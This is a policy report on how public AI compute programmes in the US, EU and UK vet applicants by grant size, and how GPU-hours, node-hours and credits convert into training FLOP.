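# Scaling User Checks to the Size of a Grant on Public AI Computers

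## Public compute grants and the case for scaling checks to their size

A public compute programme uses public money to grant outside users, mostly academic researchers and small firms, time on AI-capable computers. Governments fund these programmes because AI research needs more specialised processors than most universities can afford. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress set up a task force to plan it under a 2020 law. The final plan was published in January 2023, and a pilot opened in 2024. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. The NSF is now establishing a long-term operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead.

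Administrators of public compute programmes must decide how closely to check each applicant before granting access. One proposal is to scale the checks to the size of the grant. Small requests would need only a short form, while large ones would require identity verification, a written justification and a review for possible misuse.

### From application to first job

Suppose a linguist at a state university wants to adapt a speech-recognition model to a language with few recordings. The rules in this example come from the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the final plan for the US programme. Programmes already running have their own application forms and grant sizes.

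Her university post makes her eligible. The Task Force wanted NAIRR to serve US-based researchers, teachers and students at academic institutions, non-profits, public agencies and federally funded research centres, plus small firms that hold certain federal research awards. Other private-sector researchers would get limited access, and only for work in the public interest.

She files what the Task Force calls a startup request, which is capped at roughly $1,000 worth of computing time and storage, about enough for one class of students for a semester. On the form, she confirms her affiliation and describes the project. Staff review the request without outside reviewers and answer in under two weeks. She completes a compulsory training course on privacy and civil rights, then signs in and finds credits in her account, which normally expire after a year. She picks a machine and submits a job,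 which is a script that specifies which program to run, on how many processors and for how long. The job waits in a queue until processors are free. A sensible first job is a test that runs for a few minutes on a single processor.

Her grant, or allocation, is a fixed amount of computer time for one project over a set period. Reserved time is commonly measured in GPU-hours or node-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training, reserved for one hour. A node-hour is one server, with all its processors, reserved for one hour. The Task Force planned around servers with four GPUs, so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, $1,000 buys 500 GPU-hours, or 125 node-hours.

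Both units measure reserved time, including time when the chips sit idle. The computation itself is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Researchers compare models in FLOP, and laws that attach duties to large models use the same unit. Programmes grant hours, however, and converting between hours and FLOP requires assumptions about the chip and how efficiently the user runs it.

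If the linguist exhausts her credits, she can file a research request. This time she writes a proposal, names her funding and estimates the computing she needs, and a panel of outside experts that meets quarterly reads it. The panel can approve the request, reject it, cut it or send her to a different machine. The startup and research tracks are two tiers: bands of allocation sizes, each with its own form, checks and decision time. The tier limit between them, the size above which the heavier checks begin, is the $1,000 cap. (The Task Force also writes of tiers of security, which depend on how sensitive the data are. A project can be tiny and still belong in the most secure of those.)

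### Four checks that look alike

Several different judgements went into the linguist's two applications, and people who discuss "vetting" for compute tend to run them together.

Eligibility depends on whether the programme exists to serve this kind of applicant. In merit review, reviewers judge whether the project is good science and whether the team can use the machine well. Identity verification confirms that the person applying is the linguist and that the university employs her. In a misuse review, someone considers whether the project or its results could cause serious harm.

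An applicant can pass one of these checks and fail another. Someone with a stolen university login looks eligible, and with a copied proposal might well pass merit review too. A real professor with an excellent plan for a drug-discovery model passes the eligibility, merit and identity checks, but the finished model may still help someone find poisons. Merit reviewers are poorly placed to notice that risk because programmes choose them for their knowledge of the science and the hardware.

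For ethics review, the Task Force wanted criteria for judging research proposals "from a privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties perspective". A reviewer applying those criteria would look for discriminatory datasets or leaked personal records, but could do the job properly without ever considering whether the model makes an attack easier.

### The GovAI comment

The idea of tying extra review to the amount of compute reached the American planners in 2022. In May the NAIRR Task Force (2022) published an interim report proposing allocation processes that were "lightweight where possible", an ethics review of all research on the system whatever its size, and tiered access to any sensitive data. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NSF then invited public comment through their *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations*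 (2022), which closed on 30 June. The published file lists 24 respondents, including Anthropic, IBM and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in Oxford.

Heim and Anderljung (2022) made four recommendations in GovAI's submission, *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, which is dated the last day for comments. Three would let academics study large pretrained models remotely, without downloading them. The fourth was a tiered scheme in which "access to larger amounts of compute comes with additional review requirements". They modelled it on the tiered access that the Task Force already wanted for sensitive data. They thought the interim report had paid too little attention to risks from the AI systems that NAIRR users would build.

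They argue for compute as the yardstick because models tend to perform better the more compute goes into training them, and a more capable model can do more good and more harm. Training compute therefore gives an early, measurable hint of how much a system will matter. Their example at the top end is PaLM, a Google language model that took more than 64 days to train on thousands of chips, at an estimated cloud cost of $9 million to $23 million.

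Heim and Anderljung thought other measures were worse than compute. Data also affect performance, but there is no agreed measure of data quality. The applicant's stated purpose is a weak guide because a system built for one use can often serve another (they cite the drug-discovery case), and because the models that take the most compute tend to be general-purpose, with abilities that surprise even their developers. Still, they did not want compute to be the sole criterion, and suggested stricter requirements in high-risk fields such as health care and biometric identification.

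For the smallest grants in Heim and Anderljung's scheme, researchers would describe their planned use and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR staff would spot-check that the actual use matched the description. For the largest, developers would follow the risk-management framework that the US standards institute, NIST, was then drafting, undergo an extended review, and accept policies on publication and later use. Heim and Anderljung also suggested options for finding and containing risks: outside audits, tests that try to make the model misbehave, early access for a few dozen researchers with a bounty for flaws, and release only through a monitored interface.

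GovAI's comment does not mention identity verification, so the version of the proposal that includes it goes further than GovAI did. Many of the strictest checks apply to the model after it has been trained. An audit or a monitored release can limit the harm from a careless team that cooperates, but it does little about an applicant who copies the trained model off the machine and disappears. That risk is the reason to check applicants before their first job runs.

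The comment gives no numerical threshold. Heim and Anderljung called setting one "a challenging task" and suggested starting with some fraction of the compute, probably in FLOP, used for the final training run of state-of-the-art systems. Researchers commonly report the compute for that run, but it excludes earlier experiments, so it is a lower bound on what development takes. Heim and Anderljung also thought the thresholds should differ by field, since the best protein-folding models need far less compute than the best language models.

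A limit set at a fixed fraction of state-of-the-art training compute would rise quickly. According to the comment, that compute had been doubling roughly every six months since 2012. At that pace, the limit would quadruple each year, and a project large enough to need heavy review one year could pass with only the short form two years later, though it would be no less capable of harm.

### What the Task Force did with the recommendation

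The NAIRR Task Force's final report contains something that resembles the recommendation to scale user checks to the size of a grant, but apparently for different reasons. The basic principle of its peer-review track is that "as the size of the request grows larger, the bar for review increases". The extra material required for a large request is a research proposal, evidence of funding and an estimate of computing needs, all of which are used in merit review to ration scarce computing time.

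In its passages on ethics, the Task Force asked for tougher acceptance criteria where a dataset or other resource is likely to be used in settings that raise heightened concerns about privacy and civil rights. It also divided the system into an open zone and a secure zone, based on users' needs and the protection the data require. Neither measure depends on the size of a project, so a large training run on public data would not face stricter ethics or security rules because of its size.

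The draft bill that the Task Force attached for Congress comes closest to GovAI's proposal. One clause would require more than one procedure for choosing users, with "increased scrutiny" depending on the type or value of the resources requested. Another would require a review process for applications that covers safety, privacy, ethics and civil rights. An administrator could combine the two clauses to do almost exactly what GovAI proposed, but the wording doesn't require this, because "scrutiny" could also mean a longer look at the science.

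There is also no good reason to credit GovAI with the size principle. The final report lists GovAI among the respondents, but *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford white paper (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), had already proposed the same two-step arrangement: a base level of computing that would satisfy most researchers without a grant competition, and a streamlined application for those with exceptional needs. The stated reason was to keep down the cost of processing awards.

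The Task Force's $1,000 startup cap, which merit review already uses as its threshold, would be an awkward place to start misuse review. Misuse review would then cover a great many projects like the linguist's second application. One per cent of PaLM's estimated training cost is $90,000 to $230,000, around 90 to 230 times the cap. Starting misuse review at that level would require a new limit within the research tier.

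### Why scale misuse review at all

The best argument for scaling checks to the size of a grant is that few people can do the reviewing. The Task Force planned an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members, meeting at least twice a year, for a system with 50,000 users at launch and 150,000 later. Staff would handle the daily work, but judging whether a biology or cybersecurity model could do serious damage takes specialists. Even a cursory 15-minute review of each of the pilot's 800 projects would take a specialist panel 200 hours.

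Most users need little computing time. The Task Force estimated that the initial system could give 50,000 people 1,000 node-hours each, or give 25,000 people that amount and still let up to 40 teams a year tackle a problem the size of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The difference implies that each team would use more than 570,000 node-hours, several hundred times an ordinary share. Carefully reviewing those 40 teams would therefore cover about half of all the computing on the system. These are planning figures, and real awards may be less uneven.

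If the most capable models take a great deal of compute to train, specialists should spend their time on the few grants that could produce one. Other applicants can then get a quick answer, which matters in a programme meant to bring in people who have never had access before. Requiring heavy paperwork from everyone would be hardest on small colleges that have no grants office to fill it in.

One assumption behind the argument is that risk rises with the size of the grant. Heim and Anderljung give a reason to doubt this in the comment itself, where they point out that adapting an existing model is typically far cheaper than training one from scratch. Someone who starts from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, benefits from all the compute its developer used, but the grant request includes none of that compute.

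The other assumption is that a programme can measure the total compute each applicant receives, when it actually receives separate requests. Under the Task Force's design, federal agencies award credits on one track and the operator's peer reviewers award them on another. Users can also receive supplements, transfer credits between accounts and buy time. A laboratory could use several of these routes at once, in good faith, and exceed the limit in total while keeping each request below it.

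## What each tier asks for in the US, European and British programmes

Public compute programmes in the United States, Europe and Britain already scale their paperwork to the size of the request. Applicants can request a few thousand GPU-hours with a form and hear back within days or weeks, but a request for a million requires a much longer proposal and may take months. An administrator could therefore add misuse review to an existing tier instead of creating a new one. How well that would work depends on what the reviewers in each tier look for now and how much time they have.

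### ACCESS

ACCESS is an American programme that allocates time on research computers, many of which the NSF funds. It accepts requests from every field, including machine learning and the humanities. Most users receive ACCESS Credits, a common currency they exchange for hours on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Use credits* lists limits of 400,000 credits for an Explore project, 1.5 million for Discover and 3 million for Accelerate. Maximize, the tier above these, awards time on named machines directly and has no overall upper limit. The amount of training compute a credit provides depends on the machine.

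The tiers' stated aim is to "align the proposal-writing effort with the level of resource needed". An Explore applicant supplies an abstract, a CV and the details of any research grant behind the work. A Discover applicant adds one page about the project. For Accelerate, ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* specifies three pages (the formal policy allows three to five), and members of a volunteer expert committee read them. ACCESS typically decides on all three kinds of request within two weeks. The operators of the chosen machine then do their own review when the researcher tries to exchange credits for hours, and they can refuse if the machine is full or unsuited to the work.

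The main document of a Maximize application runs to ten pages, with up to five more for timings from test runs. The full committee meets only twice a year, so a team that discovers in October 2026 that it needs a Maximize award cannot apply until 15 December or start computing until 1 April 2027.

ACCESS tightened its identity rules after an NSF notice of July 2025. Every user must now belong to a known organisation and register with an email address from that organisation. Users can't register with Gmail addresses, and retired and self-employed researchers don't qualify. Users must also have no association with the countries and organisations on several US government lists, including the state sponsors of terrorism and the Entity List of foreign parties under export restrictions. If one user's email address doesn't match their stated employer, the whole project can't submit requests. The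 project leader must ensure that everyone added later qualifies.

These rules make it harder to apply under an invented affiliation, but they wouldn't stop someone with a stolen university login. They are the same for projects of every size, from Explore to Maximize, except that graduate students may lead only Explore and Discover projects, and only with their adviser's support.

Reviewers apply the same criteria at every tier, but more strictly as the request grows. The criteria are sound methods, a research plan that fits the question, efficient use of the machine, and a request that matches the grant supporting the research. An applicant at any tier can meet them all without mentioning what harm the results might do.

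### The NAIRR pilot and its new operations centre

The running pilot is rather different from the Task Force's plan, with its $1,000 cap and quarterly panels. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a short route for start-up projects, a longer one for research, and separate routes for teaching and for close partnerships with companies.

A start-up project lasts up to three months and uses a single machine or service. The applicant completes an online form, may attach one page, and gets a review within two weeks. The project is meant for learning the system and running tests, so that a later request for more time can be based on measurements. Dahan and colleagues define start-up projects by duration and number of machines, without a cap in GPU-hours, so they are only loosely a size tier.

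Research applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages. Reviews take place about once a month, with two or more reviewers for each proposal, depending on its size and complexity. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and may change the amount or the machine. Applicants hear within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks.

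The six criteria for research projects are fit with the pilot's focus areas, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the pilot's resources, the team's experience, and a justified estimate of the hours. None concerns misuse. Applicants must disclose export-controlled code, proprietary data and health records in the section on support needs, presumably so that the committee can choose a machine that is allowed to hold them. A project using only public data and ordinary software would have nothing to disclose there, even if it produced a dangerous model.

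The identity requirements resemble those at ACCESS. Users must work through an eligible organisation physically located in the United States. The proposal lists every team member, including students, with titles and affiliations. Some restricted federal facilities also require citizenship information, so the extent of the checks depends partly on which machine the committee picks.

The NSF funded the planned operations centre in September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). They will build a single national portal, coordinate the government, university and company resources, and take over appropriate functions from the pilot. The announcement contains no new tiers or review rules, so applicants should expect the pilot's for now. The portal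 may matter more for user checks than anything else in the award, because if all requests arrive in one place, the operators need to build an identity check only once and could add a question about misuse to every form at once.

### EuroHPC's AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the EU body that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. In its traditional science programme, bigger projects take longer to review. The slides in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) list two weeks from the cut-off date for benchmarking and code development, four months of peer review for regular projects, and six months for extreme-scale ones.

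Small AI firms get much quicker treatment. EuroHPC JU runs a separate industrial track, with three tiers, on its AI Factories, which are supercomputers with data facilities and support staff. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) set aside up to 30% of the body's share of computer time for this track, free of charge to small and medium-sized AI companies.

EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises beginners access within two working days, based on a brief application. Staff check that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible, and they handle requests in the order they arrive, with no competition between them.

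The cap for Playground appears to be 5,000 GPU-hours. *Get access*, from the Czech national supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, offers new users up to that amount for up to three months, with access in two working days. NCC Montenegro's *DeepMark Approved GPU Resources through AI Factory Playground Access* reports that a start-up working on watermarks for AI-generated content received exactly 5,000 GPU-hours for three months on Leonardo, an Italian machine. The matching figures from two centres support this cap, but EuroHPC JU lists Playground resources machine by machine, so it could differ elsewhere.

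Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days. The full allocation would keep about 23 GPUs running continuously for three months. Larger requests go to Large Scale, where projects can last a year and a panel of experts compares the applications. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list two cut-off dates a month, with evaluation after each.

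On all three tiers, applicants must be industrial users established in an EU or associated country. No question about misuse appears in the published descriptions of the tiers, and at the lower two there would be little time for one. A programme that has promised a start-up 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days cannot wait for a biosecurity specialist to review the proposal unless it keeps specialists on call.

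Scientists have their own route to the AI Factories, with peer review that takes about a month. EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* announces a focus on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", which might prompt a reviewer to consider harm. In a related call for AI and data-intensive projects, EuroHPC JU lists the criteria as excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, so a reviewer would have to raise any concern about misuse under one of those.

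### The UK AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers run with universities and chip companies. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GPUs. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, handles applications with the government's business and science department.

The Gateway route is for first-time users and small experiments, and gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. Under the Gateway rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of staff gives each application a "light touch review" against three criteria. The project must fit the programme and use AI in a new way, describe outputs that will benefit the team and others, and support government priorities such as the industrial strategy. Staff make awards every fortnight, and successful applicants can expect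 to start about a month after applying. Everyone on the team needs a personal email address from their organisation, and the project leader needs an employment contract that outlasts the project.

Rapid Access offers twice as many hours in about half the time. A small or medium-sized British company can get 20,000 GPU-hours within two weeks, again after a light review by one member of staff. The company must have a registration number from Companies House, the British company register. The number proves only that the company exists, so UKRI relies on an employment contract to show that the applicant works there. UKRI designed the route to be fast so that start-ups can respond quickly to market opportunities, not because of the size of the grant.

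Neither route has a criterion specifically about misuse. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists three criteria for Rapid Access, one of which is whether anyone has raised concerns about the project's compliance information. Staff could use that criterion to stop a worrying project. But the Gateway form lists compliance alongside project costs and subsidy history, so staff may well read it as a question about subsidy law.

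UKRI's expectations on "trusted research" also apply to both routes. They cover due diligence on partners at home and abroad, to keep collaborations "as open as possible, and as secure as necessary". This security check covers the people and organisations in the project, so a British team with no foreign partners could easily meet the expectations and still train something harmful.

The top tier is called Open Access. Its latest round, described in the government's *AI open access call* (2026), closed on 17 July 2026 and offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, in fields such as fusion, medicine and engineering biology. The round also included work on AI for discovery, which an earlier Innovator call had covered. The largest grant would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for nearly 11 days. The round's budget was 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 of the smallest grants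 or five of the largest.

Each applicant in this round had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the deadline lost their own application. UKRI used separate pools so that nobody could improve their own chances by marking down a rival. Reviewers scored four things: fit with the priority areas and credible results; ambition; evidence that the team had used GPUs before and needed more; and "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", including how the team would manage them.

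That last criterion comes closer to a misuse question than anything else in these programmes, and it applies only to large grants, as Heim and Anderljung wanted. But as with the Task Force's ethics criteria, an applicant could satisfy it without mentioning misuse. The reviewers are other applicants for GPU time, so a materials scientist may have to judge whether a protein model is dangerous. The procedure is also the same for 50,000 GPU-hours as for 28 times that amount. Each reviewer's five proposals mix large and small requests, and there is no extra step for the few large enough for a big training run.

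The British and European programmes both set a threshold at 50,000 GPU-hours, and requests just above it go through competitive review. A European start-up asking for slightly less gets an answer within four working days, but none of these three British routes would accept a first request for 45,000 GPU-hours.

### The US Department of Energy

The Department of Energy owns two of the world's most powerful research computers, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois. Its main programme for outside users is INCITE, which allocates up to 60% of the time on both. INCITE expects its 2027 awards to be 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine, and anyone who wants more must talk to the managers first. Researchers and companies from any country can apply.

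INCITE also discourages small requests. Anyone who wants less than 20% of the average award will usually do better with one of the department's two other programmes. The computing centres award Director's Discretionary time year-round for tests and preparation. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is a yearly competition for between 10% and 30% of the time on Frontier, Aurora and two smaller machines, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The call for the 2026–27 allocation year went out in November 2025.

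INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* calls for a narrative of up to 15 pages, a management plan, a table of milestones with the node-hours for each, measurements of how the software performs at scale, and a biographical sketch of each leader that lists recent collaborators. An international panel judges the science, and staff at the computing centres judge whether the team can use the machine. The latest call closed on 15 June 2026, with results due in November.

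INCITE's instructions forbid applicants to include their citizenship, birth date or home address, because merit reviewers should not consider them. The scientific panel therefore plays no part in identity checks, which come after the decision. Each institution on a winning project must sign a user agreement before its researchers can log in, and the computing centre then follows its own procedures for opening accounts. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the reviewers who best understand the project know little about who the applicants are, and the staff who open the accounts may not know much about the proposed work.

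The proposal has no section on misuse. Applicants must declare sensitive information, including export-controlled software, and INCITE extends this to "the intent of the research" and to the output data. Under a broad reading, this would cover a model with dangerous abilities. But the rule appears in a passage about preventing data leaks and is meant to help the centre choose suitable safeguards. An applicant who planned to misuse the results would be unlikely to disclose it there.

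### Rationing, readiness and harm

Judging by their published criteria, these programmes seem to have built their tiers to ration scarce computing time and to find out who is ready to use it. Any screening for harm looks incidental. The criteria aren't conclusive evidence, since a reviewer can object to an alarming proposal on grounds they don't include, so it also helps to look at why requests fail.

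Most refusals and cuts at ACCESS happen because the applicant has not justified the amount of time requested. ACCESS can reject a Maximize proposal outright for leaving out performance data or for failing to say what other computers the team could use. If the committee still recommends more time than is available, ACCESS applies a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones. At UKRI, staff sort Gateway and Open Access applications into three groups, then use partial randomisation within the top two to decide who gets the hours. A lottery like this is a fair way to choose between good projects when there isn't enough time for all of them, but it is not a sensible way to deal with projects that might be dangerous.

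The smallest tiers fit the same explanation. NAIRR's start-up projects, UKRI's Gateway and the Energy Department's discretionary time all let people run tests and collect the measurements that a larger request needs. By the time a team reaches the top tier, it has usually shown that it can run big jobs efficiently. This is good evidence that the team won't waste its hours, but not that its intentions are good. A malicious team is more worrying if it can use a thousand GPUs well.

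Programmes also waive parts of the review for applicants whom another body has already approved. When a peer-reviewed research grant supports a project, ACCESS does not review the science again, even at Maximize. EuroHPC JU passes industrial applicants with certain European Innovation Council awards without further evaluation, and does the same for EU-funded projects on the scientific route. These waivers avoid duplicate reviews, but they are safe against misuse only if the original funder considered it, which a merit panel may not have done. A programme that added a misuse question to its merit review would need to make sure that the waiver didn't cover that question.

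Openness requirements can also make it harder to contain a dangerous model. ACCESS accepts only work that the researchers intend to publish, and the NAIRR pilot requires researchers to make their research products openly available. This generally benefits taxpayers and lets outsiders notice a bad project. But if a finished model turns out to be dangerous, the team has already promised to release it. Releasing it through a monitored interface, as GovAI suggests, would need an exception to these rules.

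Some security checks, such as the restricted lists at ACCESS and the trusted-research rules in Britain, are deliberate attempts to keep certain people and organisations off public computers. They concern who the applicant and partners are, and they apply to small projects as well as large ones. The scientific review, by contrast, gets more demanding as projects get larger. There is almost no review of possible harm from the finished model at any project size, except for one of the four criteria in the British Open Access call.

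The existing tiers would give a designer some of the process for scaling checks to grant size, but few of the checks themselves. Applications to Maximize, INCITE and Open Access already take weeks or months, so a specialist could read the riskiest proposals in that time without delaying anyone. Adding checks to Fast Lane and Rapid Access would be harder, because their main benefit is speed and they give tens of thousands of GPU-hours to small companies, many of which will be new to the programme.

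The last column of the table covers only published criteria and call descriptions.

| Tier | Size of grant | Documents | Who reviews | Decision time | Identity and affiliation | Misuse question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | Up to 400,000 credits | Abstract, CV | ACCESS, on a rolling basis | About 2 weeks | Matching organisational email; restricted lists | None |
| ACCESS Discover | Up to 1.5 million credits | One page, CV | ACCESS, on a rolling basis | About 2 weeks | Same as Explore | None |
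| ACCESS Accelerate | Up to 3 million credits | Three pages, CV | Committee members | About 2 weeks | Same as Explore | None |
| ACCESS Maximize | No overall limit; awarded in machine time | Ten pages, performance data, CVs | Full committee, twice a year | 6 weeks or more from closing date | Same as Explore | None |
| NAIRR start-up | One resource, up to 3 months | Form, optional page | Pilot reviewers | 2 weeks | Eligible organisation in the US | None |
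| NAIRR research | Use within 12 months | Up to three pages | Two or more peer reviewers, then a matching committee | Up to 3 months | Full team list; citizenship for some facilities | None; restricted code and data disclosed |
| EuroHPC JU Playground | Apparently up to 5,000 GPU-hours | Brief application | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days | Industrial user in an eligible country | None |
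| EuroHPC JU Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | Online form | Rolling assessment, first come, first served | 4 working days | Same as Playground | None |
| EuroHPC JU Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Online form | Expert panel | After one of two monthly cut-off dates | Same as Playground | None |
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | Form and two attachments | One member of staff | About 1 month to access | Organisational email, employment contract | None; trusted-research rules apply |
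| AIRR Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | Form and attachments | One member of staff | Up to 2 weeks to access | Companies House number, employment contract | Compliance concerns only |
| AIRR Open Access (closed) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Form and scored answers | Fellow applicants | Earliest start 5 weeks after closing date | Contract or substantial relationship with the organisation | Responsible research, scored |
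| INCITE | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | 15-page narrative, performance data, biographies | International panel and centre staff | About 5 months from closing date | Agreement signed by each institution | None; sensitive data declared |

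## Converting GPU-hours, node-hours and credits into training compute

To compare tier limits set in GPU-hours, node-hours and credits, an administrator has to convert them all into FLOP. The calculation is short, but it includes utilisation, which is a guess until the project has run.

### The formula

Training compute (FLOP) = accelerators × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, with time in seconds, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers need it to work out whether their models are large enough for certain EU rules to apply.

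Accelerators are the chips that do the training, usually GPUs. Multiplying their number by the hours they run gives GPU-hours, so a grant stated in GPU-hours already combines the first two terms. The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak FLOP per second is the chip's top speed under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that speed a real training run achieves.

A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Training usually uses 16 bits, but the same chip can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a team that switches from 16 bits to 8 can get up to twice as many FLOP from the same grant.

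Manufacturers' headline speeds often assume sparsity. If half of a model's parameters are zero, in a regular pattern, some chips can skip those multiplications and double their top speed. Ordinary training is dense, so the chip has to do all the multiplications. NVIDIA lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the fastest version of its H100, a GPU common on research machines. It explains in the data sheet that this figure assumes sparsity and that the speed without it is half as high. The dense peak is therefore about 989 trillion, the figure the Commission also uses for this chip.

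Using 1,979 trillion operations per second in the formula for an ordinary 16-bit run gives twice the right answer. That figure is also the correct dense peak for 8-bit numbers, so an officer who sees it on an application needs to ask which precision the team plans to use. The PCIe version of the H100, a plug-in card, is slower, with a dense 16-bit peak of about 757 trillion.

Utilisation is harder to estimate. Chips spend part of every run waiting for data from memory or results from other chips, and language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. The calculations below use 40%, the middle of the range, unless stated otherwise. Officers should be careful with the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software reports. It is usually the share of time the chip was busy, and a chip can be busy almost all the time while running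 at a third of its peak speed.

### What a grant in GPU-hours can train

At 989 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour (10¹⁸ is a 1 followed by 18 zeros). On chips of this class, the 10,000 GPU-hours that UKRI offers through Gateway come to about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. EuroHPC JU's Fast Lane has a maximum of 50,000 GPU-hours, which was also the minimum for Britain's Open Access call. That comes to about 7 × 10²² FLOP. The largest Open Access grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours, comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

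As a rule of thumb, the compute needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission applies this rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A full Fast Lane grant on H100s would therefore be almost enough to train a small but useful language model from scratch.

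Reviewers can also use the rule to check whether a request makes sense. Suppose a team wants to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4,200 H100-hours. If the team requests 50,000 hours, a reviewer should ask what the other 45,800 are for. There may be a good answer, such as repeated experiments or generating training data, but the question costs very little to ask. (Some models use only part of their network for each token. For those, the reviewer should count only the parameters in use.)

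A limit in GPU-hours allows less compute on older machines. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. On that assumption, 50,000 GPU-hours yield about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of what the same grant yields on H100s. Newer chips will yield more.

### Node-hours on Frontier

Converting node-hours also requires the number of accelerators in each node. Frontier has four AMD MI250X accelerators per node, each with a 16-bit peak of about 383 trillion operations per second. Each MI250X contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs, so a user may see eight GPUs per node. Multiplying eight by the speed of a whole MI250X would double the compute estimate.

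ALCC, the Energy Department's yearly competition, shows how much can depend on utilisation. In 2024, the Department of Energy's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* set the largest request on Frontier at 5.5 million node-hours, a quarter of the hours available to the programme. If the chips ran at full speed, the calculation would be:

5.5 million × 4 × 3,600 × 383 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A project at the 2024 cap would use about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40%. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the project would exceed that threshold at about 33% utilisation. An administrator applying the same threshold to grants would have had to predict a run's utilisation to within a few percentage points before it started.

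The Department of Energy's cap is now much lower, at 2.0 million node-hours on Frontier, a tenth of the 20 million available. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 4.4 × 10²⁴ at 40%. Even at 60%, a single year's request would stay below 10²⁵. But the department's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 lets applicants request time for up to three years, with a renewal proposal for each later year. A project that received the full 2.0 million in all three years would use about 1.0 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as one at the 2024 cap.

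The department says the cap is meant to distribute projects and hours fairly. Over the same period, it raised the cap on Aurora from 1.38 million to 2.0 million node-hours as more of that machine's time became available. A misuse review that used either cap to limit projects' training compute would depend on a number that the department changes for other reasons.

### Why credits resist conversion

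An ACCESS credit corresponds to about one hour on one core of an ordinary processor, or one gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. A GPU-hour uses more credits because it delivers more computing. Each machine has its own exchange rate, which its operator can change, so a grant in credits has no definite value in FLOP until the researcher exchanges the credits for time on a particular machine.

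The Explore tier's 400,000 credits, for example, convert to about 6,000 GPU-hours on Anvil, a machine at Purdue University, according to Purdue RCAC's *Get Access to Anvil*. If these are A100-hours, they yield about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. On Jetstream2, a research cloud, one credit converts to one service unit, and Jetstream2's *Instance Flavors* lists a rate of 128 units per H100-hour. The same credits therefore give 3,125 H100-hours, or about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about half as many hours as on Anvil but 1.7 times the compute. H100s aren't available by default on Jetstream2, so a researcher would have to justify needing one. They could also use all the credits on ordinary processors or storage, which would be of little use for training a large model.

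Exchange rates can also change how much compute a tier can provide without any change to the tier itself. In July 2024, Jetstream2 (2024) halved its rate for A100s from 128 units an hour to 64. Explore's 400,000 credits had covered 3,125 A100-hours there and now covered 6,250. This doubled the tier's potential training compute on that machine, but the application form and ACCESS's checks stayed the same.

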